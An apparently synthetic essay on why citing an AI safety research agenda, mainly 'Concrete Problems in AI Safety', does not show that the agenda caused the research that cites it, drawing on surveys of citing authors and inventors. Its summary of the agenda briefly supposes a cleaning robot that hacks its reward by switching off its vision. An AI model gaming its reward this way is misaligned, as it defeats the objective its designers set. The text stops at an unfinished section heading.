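# Why citing an AI safety agenda does not show the agenda caused the research

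## What a citation of an agenda records, and what "caused" means

AI safety researchers try to find and prevent unintended or harmful behavior in AI systems. They often publish agendas, which list research problems they want others to work on and are sometimes called roadmaps or lists of open problems. The best known is probably *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Google Scholar listed 3,661 citations of it in late 2025, but that count alone does not show that the agenda shaped the field.

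Serious work does conclude that the agenda caused later research, usually as background and without argument. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at twelve conferences. In their short history of safety research, they describe the 2016 agenda and then write, "From this agenda, key interventions emerged." They name alignment, control (constraining harmful behavior) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, include the agenda in a short list of papers that redirected machine learning, and write that its proposed directions "turned out to structure much of the subsequent alignment literature".

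Neither paper offers evidence about what researchers would have done without the agenda. Yang and colleagues say they picked their list by hand. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how readers receive ideas. The same caution applies to using a citation count to support their sentence about the agenda.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, come closer to inferring influence from citation counts. They used a map that groups publications by their citation links, and they called the most-cited works in each area "foundational" because these usually seemed to have become touchstones. In a cluster of 1,268 publications on AI risk and the future of AI, *Concrete Problems* came second. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular 2005 book that many AI researchers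 regard with skepticism, came first by a wide margin. Few people would conclude that Kurzweil set the research program of AI safety. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) was also in the top four, but Toner and Acharya suspected that many authors cited it just to mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines and vice versa. The ranking counts citations regardless of why authors made them.

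### The 2016 agenda and where it came from

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. It is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It explains them with a fictional office-cleaning robot and sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong.

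The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room has no reason to avoid the vase in its path (negative side effects), and one that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, because the robot cannot ask about every object on the floor whether somebody wants it back (scalable oversight). The remaining two problems arise from learning. A robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested approaches and experiments for each problem.

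Much of the document reviews older work. Amodei explained why in a podcast interview, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had found work on the separate problems scattered across largely unrelated parts of machine learning, and often tied to one application. He thought it would be useful to combine a review with an agenda and update them with the previous three or four years of progress in neural networks. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge a sizable earlier literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and a smaller one on side effects and reward hacking. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, granted that the research community had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), dated the day the paper came out, mentions that some of the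 problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning agents.

So a later author working on safe exploration had plenty of other work to draw on, and may have cited the agenda as a convenient review instead of listing a dozen older references.

Historians of the field also disagree about how much credit the agenda deserves. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) instead attribute the inflow of talent and money after 2014 to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to the success of deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks. They never name *Concrete Problems* in the main text, although they describe later benchmarks for side effects, safe exploration and the gaming of rewards. The omission is only weak evidence against the agenda's influence, because their subject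 is risk to human survival and *Concrete Problems* deliberately avoided extreme scenarios.

The same claim could be made about newer agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) succeeds *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, hope among other things to "inform research funding". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) had published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* five months earlier. At least five people, including Stephen Casper, contributed to both 2026 documents. If a 2027 paper cites both, it will be hard to tell which one influenced the research, if either did.

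### What would have happened without it

To say that an agenda caused a piece of research is to make a claim about what the team would have done, and when, if nobody had published the agenda. The agenda's *counterfactual influence* is the difference between the research the team did and the research it would have done without the agenda. Nobody can observe the research that would have been done, so every claim about influence, including the claim that there was none, rests on an estimate of it.

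Amodei and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when considering how to discourage a robot from causing side effects. One way is to penalize the robot for the difference between the future it brings about and the future that would have followed if it had stayed passive. They point out that the passive baseline is not always easy to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy is not being passive.

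Whether an agenda caused later research also depends heavily on the baseline. "Without the agenda" could mean that the six authors never had these ideas, or that they had them and talked about them to everyone they knew but never published the list. For a claim about a published document, the second baseline is the right one. The choice matters in practice. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, recommended the paper in the week it appeared as a guide to the research it would be most excited to fund, and disclosed that four of the authors were its friends and technical advisors. Those four might have steered grants toward the same problems without the paper.

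The word "caused" is also ambiguous. Suppose a team starts a project because it read an agenda, but would otherwise have started the same project a month later after reading a similar list. The agenda prompted the work in the ordinary sense, but its counterfactual influence was only to make the project start a month earlier. A historian may want to know what prompted the work, and an interviewee asked "what gave you the idea?" will tell them, but someone deciding whether agendas are worth paying for needs to know the counterfactual influence.

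R₁ and R₀ can differ in several ways, which people tend not to distinguish when they say an agenda "shaped" research. The cases below are invented.

- The project exists at all. A doctoral student in control theory, who had meant to write about drone navigation, reads the pages on side effects and writes a thesis on robots that leave a room as they found it. Nobody else would have written it.
- The project comes sooner. A laboratory has put safe exploration on its list for 2018, once its simulator is ready. The agenda persuades the head of the group to begin in 2016 with a cruder simulator. By 2020 the literature looks much the same as it would have anyway, and the gain is the two years in between.
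- Different people do it. Two groups could study reward hacking. The agenda attracts one of them, which publishes first, and the other, which would have found the same result at about the same time, turns to something else.
- The method changes. A team is already building a household robot that avoids breakage, using a list of fragile objects compiled by hand. From the agenda its members take the idea of a general penalty on disturbance, and they throw the list away.
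- Only the presentation changes. A group has finished its experiments on a helicopter that learns without crashing. While writing the introduction, one of its members describes the result as progress on safe exploration and adds the reference.

These effects differ greatly in value, and their value can depend on the scale considered. In the third case, the agenda changed the careers of two groups but made no difference to knowledge about reward hacking. Even a project that would not otherwise exist may be a smaller gain than it seems. If the student had been about to write on interpretability rather than on drones, AI safety would have gained a thesis on one of its problems and lost one on another. This is *displacement*, in which researchers move from one safety problem to another, changing the mix of safety work but not the total.

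### Four explanations of one reference

Suppose a 2018 paper about a robot that avoids breaking things opens by describing negative side effects as an open problem in AI safety, and cites *Concrete Problems*. That citation could have come about in at least four ways.

The authors may have read the agenda and chosen their topic, timing or method differently as a result. The reference is then a *substantive citation*, meaning a citation of a work that affected the citing authors' research choices. The first four invented cases could all produce one.

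Researchers may also have planned, or even finished, a project before using the agenda to explain to readers why it mattered. Such a *framing citation* presents the project as an answer to a problem on the agenda. It is tempting because a list signed by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley helps convince a skeptical reviewer that the problem is respectable. The agenda's own review shows that a good deal of work that could be framed this way already existed in 2016.

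A third possibility is a *common cause*, such as a new model capability, that led both to the agenda and to the research citing it. Amodei and colleagues name three trends that made accidents more pressing: the growing promise of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. Other laboratories were watching the same trends. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that safety research was already increasing from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) attributes part of the growth since 2016 to deep learning. A common cause is harder to spot than framing because the order of events can suggest that the agenda caused the research. A team may read the agenda, approve of it, and then start work on a problem from its list, even though it would have done the same research anyway. Cases like this will follow the 2026 Singapore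 document, because its contributors revised their priorities in response to the spread of autonomous AI agents and a rise in misuse, which other safety researchers have seen too.

Finally, a citation may be *ceremonial*, meaning that authors include it because papers on the subject customarily cite that work. Once most papers on side effects cite *Concrete Problems*, leaving it out looks like ignorance, and a reviewer may ask for it. Unlike a framing citation, which helps make a case to the reader, a ceremonial citation could be removed without weakening the paper.

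More than one of the four explanations can be true of the same paper. A common cause explains the research but not the citation, so custom or framing has to explain the citation. Co-authors can also have different histories. For example, a student may have found the topic in the agenda, while the supervisor had meant to work on it for years. The citation shows only that somebody on the team knew of the agenda, or at least its title and reputation, by the time the paper was released. It doesn't show when or why the team chose its problem.

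An agenda can also cause research that never cites it. A researcher who read Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2016 might have written a grant proposal to fit it, won the grant, and published papers that cite only the technical literature. The agenda would have caused that research through the funder, but a citation count would not include it. Citation counts can therefore overstate or understate an agenda's influence.

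These distinctions affect how much a funder pays for each additional project. Suppose an agenda costs $300,000 to convene and write, and 600 papers cite it. If 60 of those papers report projects that would not otherwise exist, the funder has paid $5,000 for each, which is very cheap. If only two do, the funder has paid $150,000 for each, and it might have been simpler to give the money to two teams. The citation count is 600 in both cases. If framing explains most of the references, the funder has bought a shared vocabulary, which has some value but is probably not what the grant report promised. If a common cause explains them, a second agenda would add little, and the funder would do better to look for problems that the same trend is not already leading people to study.

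Anyone writing an agenda needs to know whether earlier agendas caused the research that cites them in order to decide what to write next. Yang and colleagues advise the position-paper tracks of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to solicit papers that give others something to build on or test, such as a benchmark or a program of experiments. Their argument relies on the observation that the influential papers on their list did this. The advice may well be good, but it assumes that those papers redirected research and that their concreteness was the reason. If *Concrete Problems* was cited mostly because of its well-known authors and its timing, someone who copies its form in 2026 should expect far fewer citations.

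## Why authors cite: what surveys of authors have found

Asking authors about their citations is one way to learn how often a citation is substantive. Sociologists and information scientists have argued about citing since the 1960s and have surveyed authors about it since the 1980s, mostly in the natural and social sciences. Their results suggest roughly what share of an agenda's citations will be substantive, before anyone examines them.

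### Paying debts and persuading readers

The older account of citing comes from Robert Merton, a sociologist of science. He saw science as a system in which people give their discoveries away and receive recognition in return, so anyone who uses another person's work owes that person a citation. *Citation Analysis* (Nicolaisen, 2007), a critical review of theories of citing, explains that Merton expected most authors to give that credit because their training and peer review push them to. If Merton was right, a citation of *Concrete Problems* is decent evidence that the citing authors used it.

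Nigel Gilbert gave a different account in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977). He thought that authors choose references their readers already consider important and correct, because these make a new claim look sound. Authors may even cite respected papers that have little to do with their own, to "shine in their reflected glory". White (2014), in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric*, quotes Gilbert's further point that a choice of references displays allegiance to one part of the scientific community. A student who cited *Concrete Problems* in 2017 identified themselves to readers as one of the people who took AI accidents seriously.

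A citation that helps to persuade or orient readers is a *rhetorical citation*. It can be substantive too, since a paper that changed somebody's research may also impress a reviewer. Terrence Brooks, an information scientist, asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa to rate seven possible motives for each of 900 references in their recent articles. About 70% of the references had more than one motive. Persuasion was the most common motive, and giving credit was the least important. Howard White, another information scientist, has pointed out that the researchers almost certainly took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which honest authors do all the time, so the result gives Gilbert less support than it seems to.

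Tests have given little support to the cynical version of Gilbert's account, in which authors mostly drop famous names. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield reasoned that if authority were the main reason to cite, authors with room for only a few references would keep the authoritative ones. In four fields they found the opposite, with authoritative works making up a smaller share of shorter reference lists. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly favor the less well known. These results are evidence against name-dropping as a general habit, but they are weaker evidence about any one famous document, because a field in which most references are honest can still have a few works that everybody cites for show.

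Merton's account also has a problem, because authors often fail to cite work that influenced them. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who were skeptical of citation counts, read 15 randomly chosen papers in the history of genetics, a subject they knew. They estimated that the papers needed about 719 references to cover the influences they could see in them. The papers contained 216, or 30%. The MacRobertses relied on their own judgment of what counted as an influence, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, authors omit more influences than they cite, and they could easily omit an agenda, particularly once its ideas have become common knowledge.

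Many citation analysts accept all this but reply, as Nicolaisen recounts, that the faults of individual reference lists even out over a large enough sample. This is true if the faults are independent. One author forgets a paper, another cites it needlessly, and the total comes out about right. But if several hundred authors cite an agenda because of the same custom, they all err in the same direction, and a larger sample adds to the error instead of cancelling it.

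### How a famous paper becomes a symbol

In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan published an early attempt to count *perfunctory citations*, passing mentions that the citing paper's argument does not need. They classified the references (706, by Nicolaisen's count) in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics that *Physical Review* published between 1968 and 1972. They judged that 41% were perfunctory and that 14% disputed the cited work.

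Other counts were lower. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra sorted the references of 43 physics articles with their own scheme and classed 20% as nonessential. In a 1989 study, engineers applied Moravcsik and Murugesan's scheme to the references in 42 of their own articles and put the share at 26%. The figure depends on the field, the scheme and who does the sorting, and outsiders may misread an author's motives. The other 59% of references in the earlier physics count weren't necessarily substantive, because a paper may need a reference to define reward hacking even if the cited document didn't influence its authors' choice of problem.

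In a 1978 study, Henry Small looked at how chemists wrote about the most-cited papers in their field, and argued that a famous paper comes to stand for a concept. Authors then use the reference much as they would use a word. Someone who writes "reward hacking" and cites *Concrete Problems* is often just telling readers which sense of the phrase they mean. This is an honest use of a citation, but the author could have picked up the concept from a colleague, a blog post or another paper's introduction, so the reference gives hardly any information about how the agenda affected the research.

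A famous agenda is unusually well suited to this use, and so to ceremonial citation, because it consists largely of named problems, each a ready-made concept. An author introducing a safety paper has to explain which problem it addresses and why that problem matters, and can do both in half a line by citing the agenda. This also takes little effort, since an author can cite an agenda after reading only its abstract or somebody else's description of it, whereas an author who cites a statistical method has usually had to make it work. Reviewers may also expect the citation. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019), a review of 41 studies published between 2006 and 2018, includes the demands of reviewers and journals among the influences on citing that authors don't control.

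Authors can also copy references from each other. A 1975 textbook on sociobiology got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Robert Broadus collected 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, and found that 23% of them repeated the error. The researchers who repeated it may well have read the article at some point, but they seem to have copied the reference from the textbook or from someone who had copied it earlier.

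In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) tested on a large scale whether more famous works receive emptier citations, and found that they do not. They mention two cases that could suggest otherwise. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who wrote a classic paper on "boundary objects", later argued that people who cite it tend to miss key characteristics of the idea. And a study of a well-known article on why organizations come to resemble each other found that many authors cite it in ways only loosely connected to its contents.

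### A survey of 9,380 authors

They began with 15 fields, including biochemistry, oncology, economics, linguistics, applied physics and electrical engineering. In each field they ranked the papers from 2000, 2005 and 2010 by number of citations, drew five at random from every percentile, and picked five papers from 2015 that cited each one. This gave obscure papers as good a chance of selection as famous ones. In February and March 2018 they emailed the 2015 papers' corresponding authors, 63,049 people, and asked each about two references in their own paper: the selected one and another from the same list, from the same field and year if possible. About 15% finished the questionnaire, with rates ranging from 12.9% in oncology to 34.1% in the history and philosophy of science. The 9,380 authors who responded gave information on 17,154 references.

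The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Respondents chose one of five answers, from "very minor" to "very major". A minor influence affected a small part of the paper, for example by adding a sentence or two to the discussion. A moderate influence affected an important part, for example by leading to an additional analysis. A major influence affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, and a very major influence motivated the entire project.

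This is close to what someone judging an agenda wants to know. When people say that an agenda shaped a piece of research, they generally mean one of the top two answers. Nobody would say it because of a sentence in the discussion section. The answer "moderate" is borderline.

Teplitskiy and colleagues left out references to the respondents' own earlier work, which made up 7.3% of the data. Of the remaining references, 53.6% had at most a minor influence, 17.6% had a major or very major one, and about 29% fell in between. "Minor" was the most common answer in every field except physical chemistry and applied physics, where it was "moderate".

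Very few references had motivated a project. *Supplementary information for How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* gives a mean answer of 2.47 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Combined with the two percentages above, those numbers imply that about 3% of references received the top answer.

Highly cited papers were more likely to have influenced the authors who cited them. Teplitskiy and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compares references cited by the same author, because people have different standards for what counts as influence. The model also adjusts for the respondent's expertise in the subject and for whether a co-author had added the reference. The estimated chance of a major or very major influence is 6.2% for a reference with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000, which is about three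 times the chance for a reference with one citation.

To find out why, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents, before they answered, how many citations the reference had and how it ranked in its field. For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, this lowered respondents' opinion of the paper's quality, novelty and significance. For papers in the top half, it made no substantial difference. Respondents also knew the contents of highly cited papers better, had learned of them earlier in the project, and had more often heard of them from a colleague or in a talk. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that researchers put more effort into reading papers with a good reputation, although they suspect that real differences in quality matter more than citation counts. A well-known agenda probably benefits in the same way. Some people cite it for show, but its fame also leads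 others to read it carefully and early enough to act on it.

Respondents to the survey also reported when they, or the co-author who had added the reference, first learned of it. They could choose before the project started, during its early, middle or late stages, or during review. The median of the 11,458 answers summarized in the supplementary information was the early stages, such as design or data collection. So in at least half of the answers, the authors learned of the reference only after the project had begun, and in at least a quarter, they learned of it in the middle stages, such as analysis, or later. A paper that the authors had not heard of when they started cannot be the reason they started, though it can still change their method.

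A famous agenda should do better than the median, since respondents had generally learned of highly cited papers sooner. But knowing about an agenda before starting a project doesn't show that it influenced the project. By 2018 many people in AI safety had probably heard of *Concrete Problems* before starting any given project, including projects it had nothing to do with.

### From the survey to an agenda

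Suppose 100 new papers cite an agenda that already has between 1,000 and 10,000 citations. If their authors answered as the model predicts, about 16 to 21 of them would report a major or very major influence. The other 80 or so would report a moderate influence at most. If "very major" answers made up the same share of the total as in the survey overall, only three or four would say that the agenda had motivated the whole project.

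For *Concrete Problems*, which has 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, the model's estimated chance is about 18 in 100. Google Scholar includes many documents that Web of Science, the database behind the survey, leaves out, but this hardly matters here. The model uses the logarithm of the citation count, so halving the count lowers the chance by only one or two percentage points.

The range of 16 to 21 may be too low. Respondents reported a major influence for 17.6% of references overall, and three quarters of the references had 50 citations or fewer, yet the model gives only about 9% for the median reference, which had 21 citations. The gap is probably there because the model describes a respondent with typical habits, while some respondents report major influence very freely and raise the average. If the model is right about how quickly the odds rise with citations, but the raw average is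 a better starting point, the estimates become about 27 in 100 at 1,000 citations and 35 in 100 at 10,000. That calculation is crude and probably errs on the high side, but it shows that the survey supports "a minority, perhaps a fifth or perhaps a third" better than any exact percentage.

Applying these figures to AI safety adds more uncertainty, because none of the 15 fields was machine learning. The closest were electrical engineering and telecommunications, and the sample came from a database of journals, whereas machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold in fields where citation metrics are less prominent. It isn't clear whether the figures for AI safety would be higher or lower. Few of the references had thousands of citations, so the data are also thin for the highly cited papers that matter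 most when assessing an agenda.

An agenda is also unusual among highly cited papers. Many famous papers contribute a technique or a theory, and an author who uses one can truthfully report a major influence on "choice of theory or method". An agenda contains little that a later project can use directly, so an author who cites one will seldom have that reason to report a major influence. But an agenda is meant to influence which projects people start, which few other papers attempt. The first difference suggests that authors would report less influence from an agenda than from other highly cited papers, the second suggests they would report more, and intuition is a poor guide to which effect is stronger.

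Leaving out self-citations matters more for some agendas than for others. *Concrete Problems* has six authors, who can account for only a small part of its citations. The 2026 Singapore document has more than 100 contributors, many of whom lead research groups, and a good share of its early citations may come from papers they co-wrote. The survey gives no rate for such papers. A high rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since a contributor may have put a problem on the list because they were already planning to work on it.

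Authors were also reporting on themselves, about three years after their papers came out. Teplitskiy and colleagues worried that respondents might be embarrassed to admit the influence of an obscure paper, or might exaggerate the influence of a famous one. They reasoned that showing respondents the citation count should make any such bias worse, but in their experiment it had no measurable effect on reported influence. This is reassuring about one kind of bias, although respondents don't need a citation count to know that a very famous paper is famous. The test also can't detect honest mistakes of memory.

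Nicolaisen's deeper objection to all such surveys is that authors are often partly unaware of why they cite one source and not another. Researchers may never notice the assumptions that most shape their choices, because they absorbed them in training. If so, a survey would understate an agenda's influence. A student who joined a safety group in 2020 might think of side effects and reward hacking as simply the topics that exist, and not credit *Concrete Problems* for the list.

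Even a perfectly accurate answer would only establish what prompted the work, and the agenda's counterfactual influence could still be much smaller.

### What inventors said about patents

Patents also contain citations, and one study has checked these against a comparison group. A patent cites earlier patents to show what already existed when the inventor applied. Economists use these citations to trace knowledge spillovers, in which one firm benefits from research that another paid for. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* (2000), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty tested whether the citations reflected real spillovers by asking each inventor about three earlier patents. The inventor's own patent cited two of them. The third was a placebo, an uncited patent from the same technical class and year. The questionnaire described all three as cited.

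Of the 166 inventors who responded, just under half rated their familiarity with a cited invention at the low end of the scale. About 38% had learned of it before or while developing their own invention, and about a third only after their own was essentially finished. The rest, a little under a third, had not heard of it before the survey. Patent lawyers and examiners also add citations, so a patent can cite work its inventor does not know. Taking the questions together, Jaffe and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the answers showed a fairly clear spillover, about half showed none, and the remaining quarter were uncertain.

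The inventors' answers also suggest caution about self-reports. About 60% named a specific way the cited invention had helped them, most often as something they could improve on, but only 38% had known of it before their own was essentially complete. Unless the questions drew very different sets of answers, roughly a fifth credited a benefit to an invention they had learned of too late for it to affect their design. Some of them may really have benefited, for example in drafting the application, but others were probably being polite or came up with an explanation afterwards.

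The placebos provide the best evidence that patent citations are still informative. Inventors rated their familiarity with more than 80% of the placebos at the lowest possible level. Jaffe and colleagues also combined four of the questions into a single score, and the cited patents scored significantly higher than the placebos. They call citations a noisy signal of spillovers, and think the total number of citations between, say, two countries can be used as a proxy for the flow of knowledge between them.

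In both surveys, about half of the citations had little or no influence behind them, while about a quarter in one and a sixth in the other reflected a clear influence. The similarity is surprising because citations in scientific papers should be more informative than those in patents. Lawyers don't add references to a paper on robot safety, and its authors have at least heard of everything they cite. Tahamtan and Bornmann drew much the same conclusion from their 41 studies, that only a small percentage of citations are influential.

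### A starting estimate

If all we know about a paper is that it cites a famous agenda, a reasonable starting estimate is about a 20% chance that the agenda had a major influence on the paper, by its authors' own account. Anything from 15% to 35% would be defensible. The chance that the agenda motivated the whole project is much lower, perhaps 3% to 6%. Both estimates are for papers picked at random from those that cite the agenda, not for the few its supporters like to mention, which were chosen because the connection looks strong.

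One in five of the 3,661 citations to *Concrete Problems* is about 730 papers, and 3% to 6% is about 110 to 220 projects. The numbers of papers and projects that would not have existed without it are probably smaller. Still, 100 projects would be a remarkable result for one document, though far fewer than 3,661.

Treating every citation as a case of influence overstates the agenda's effect about fivefold. But using citation counts to compare the agenda with an ordinary safety paper tends to understate the agenda's relative influence, because a famous document has more influence per citation. If one paper has 3,000 citations and another has 30, the first has probably influenced more than 100 times as many research projects.

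The same starting estimate makes it unlikely that a famous agenda had no effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agenda had a major influence on each of 20 papers citing it, and the chances are independent, the probability that it had a major influence on none of them is about 1%. If the chance that it motivated each project is only 3% to 6%, the probability that it motivated none of the 20 is much higher, between 29% and 54%.

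## Reading the sentence in which the agenda is cited

The easiest way to improve on the 20% starting estimate is to read the passages that mention the agenda, which takes a few minutes per paper and doesn't require anyone's cooperation. But readers are bad at telling from a text why its authors cited something, so the estimate should usually change less than the wording seems to justify.

### A coding procedure

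Researchers have studied citations of other famous works by reading each citing passage and labeling it by hand. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe two such studies. One found 578 citing passages in 328 papers that cite the organizational theorist Karl Weick, and the other found 496 in 301 papers that cite an article by Walsh and Ungson. In both studies, the papers averaged fewer than two citing passages each.

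Someone assessing an agenda can draw a random sample of citing papers and take each one through these steps:

1. Find every mention of the agenda, including mentions without a formal reference, such as "the cleaning robot of Amodei et al."
2. Count the mentions. For each, note the section of the paper and whether the agenda stands alone or in a group of references.
3. Read at least the sentences before and after.
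4. Give each mention one of the five codes below, and a second code if another fits almost as well.
5. Have a second person code the same passages without seeing the first person's answers.

The number and location of mentions deserve attention because they were the most useful clues in an early attempt to automate this kind of reading. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, labeled 465 citations in computational linguistics as important if the citing paper used or extended the cited work, and as incidental otherwise. They labeled 14.6% as important. They then tested single clues, each time setting the program to catch 90% of the important citations. When the program used only the number of mentions in each section, 37% of the citations it flagged were important. When it used only the similarity of the two papers' abstracts, the figure was 14%, no better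 than flagging everything, so a shared subject doesn't show that one paper influenced the other.

The third step guards against a mistake that Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, found in their own automatic system. One citing sentence only described ImageNet, a large image database, and looked like background, but the sentence before it showed that the citing authors had built their dataset on ImageNet.

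The example sentences in this table are invented.

| Code | Example | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General background | "AI systems can fail in many ways (agenda and four other works)." | The authors knew of the agenda, perhaps only by reputation. | Whether it shaped a choice they no longer thought worth explaining |
| Framing | "Side effects are a central problem in AI safety (agenda)." | The authors expected the agenda to help readers see why the topic matters. | Whether they chose the topic before or after reading it |
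| Use of a definition or test | "We adopt the agenda's definition of reward hacking." | The agenda affected part of the work, if only its wording. | Whether another source would have served equally well |
| Direct answer to a listed problem | "We address the problem of scalable oversight posed in the agenda." | The agenda may have affected the choice of problem. | Whether the project was already under way |
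| Criticism | "The agenda's five problems leave out deliberate misuse." | The authors probably know the agenda's contents. | Whether the disagreement prompted the research or only supplied an opening paragraph |

The codes describe sentences, which may or may not accurately reflect how the authors came to do the research. A sentence coded as a direct answer may be either a substantive citation or a framing citation.

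Few citing sentences will criticize the agenda. In the study of Walsh and Ungson's article, only 3.4% of the passages citing it were critical. An agenda may have many critics even if none of 50 sampled papers criticizes it, because its critics may mostly ignore it or criticize it elsewhere.

### Six passages from two papers

Six passages from two 2021 papers on negative side effects show how the procedure works in practice. They illustrate the codes but can't show how common each one is. Papers on other topics, or papers citing newer agendas, could look quite different.

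In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) trained agents in SafeLife, a set of grid-based test environments, and measured how much the agents disturbed objects that the task gave them no reason to protect. The paper mentions *Concrete Problems* at least five times, which is a lot compared with the two studies above.

- In the introduction, they group it with one other document among "the most exhaustive surveys" of safety issues. This is general background, and it treats the agenda as a review.
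- In the next sentence, they list broad areas of concern with one reference each, and the agenda is the reference for side effects. This is general background too. For safe exploration, which is also on the agenda, they cite a work by Garcia and Fernandez instead.
- The next section opens by calling negative side effects "a key issue in AI safety", with the agenda as the only reference. This is framing.
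- Further on, they describe the agenda's suggestion that an agent could learn a penalty on impact in one setting and carry it over to another. This is general background by the code, but it shows that somebody on the team knew a specific proposal in the agenda.
- In the section on measurement, they write that SafeLife's definition of a side effect "echoes" the agenda's and that of a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Levinstein.

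The last of these is hard to code. The passage is about a definition that the team used in its experiments, so a coder might reasonably choose "use of a definition or test". But the definition came from SafeLife's creators, and "echoes" indicates only a resemblance to the agenda. The creators may have borrowed from the agenda, or they may have compared the world with and without the agent because that is an obvious way to define a side effect. General background is the safer code, with "use of a definition" as the second choice. Reading how SafeLife's creators cite the agenda would help, since any influence on this part of the project probably came through them.

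Together, the five mentions might justify putting the chance that the agenda had a major influence on this paper somewhat above 20%, mainly because of their number and the detail in the fourth.

The sixth passage is hard for a different reason. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses methods that penalize an agent for changing its environment. Lindner and his co-authors begin their related-work section with *Concrete Problems*, which they say reviewed side effects and discussed such penalties. They continue, "Since then, several concrete approaches" have appeared. This shows that the agenda came first, not that it caused what followed, though many readers would take it to mean that the agenda started the line of research. Lindner and his co-authors are also describing other people's research, and they may not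 know why those people began it. The best code is probably framing, because the passage places their topic in a line of work that begins with the agenda, but general background would be defensible.

None of the six passages is a direct answer or a criticism. In a later section, Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline in which the agent does nothing is not always safe, since doing nothing while driving on a highway would probably cause a crash. *Concrete Problems* had made a similar point about a robot that stops while carrying something heavy, but Lindner and colleagues don't cite it there. They may have thought of the point independently, which wouldn't be difficult, or one of them may have picked it up from the agenda years earlier. Coding the citing passages would miss the influence in the second case.

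### How well readers guess authors' reasons

*Readers' Perceptions of Authors' Citation Behaviour* (Willett, 2013) compared readers' judgments of why works were cited with authors' own accounts. It used ten articles by staff of the Information School at the University of Sheffield, all published a few months earlier. One author of each article picked the ten citations they considered most important and chose a reason for each from a list of 18. Then 24 of their colleagues and research students read one or more of the articles and guessed the reasons, producing 45 sets of ten guesses.

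On average, readers matched the author on 2.1 citations out of ten. In seven of the 45 sets they matched on none, and nobody matched on all ten. Picking reasons at random would have produced about 0.6 matches, so the readers learned something from the text, but not much. When Willett merged the 18 reasons into ten broader ones, the average rose to 2.8. When he let authors and readers name alternative reasons and accepted any overlap, it rose to 4.3. Readers also disagreed with each other. Six people read the same article, and no two agreed on more than half of its citations.

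The study is small and covers a single subject, but its readers had the advantages of knowing the field and working alongside the authors. An outsider coding AI safety papers would have neither. However, a scheme with five codes should produce more matches than one with 18, although some of the extra matches would occur by chance.

Other studies report much better agreement, but usually between one reader and another. For part of their sample, Valenzuela and colleagues had two experts decide whether each citation was important or incidental, and the two agreed 93.9% of the time. That is good agreement, even though most citations are incidental and two people guessing at random in the right proportions would agree about 75% of the time. But the experts had an easier question, because the text of a paper usually shows whether it uses somebody's algorithm. To judge an agenda's influence, we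 need to know why the researchers chose their topic, which the text usually doesn't show.

Suppose that authors on whom the agenda had a major influence are three times as likely as other citing authors to write a sentence that a coder would call a direct answer. Finding such a sentence would raise the chance of a major influence from the starting estimate of 20% to about 43%. If those authors are also half as likely as others to mention the agenda only as general background, a paper with only background mentions would have about an 11% chance. Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for agendas, and they could easily be smaller or larger. But with ratios like these, a major influence would be less likely than not even after finding a direct answer, and 1,000 papers with only background mentions would include about 110 on which the agenda had a major influence. Excluding those 110 papers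 would be as bad a mistake as counting every direct answer.

### What automatic classifiers add

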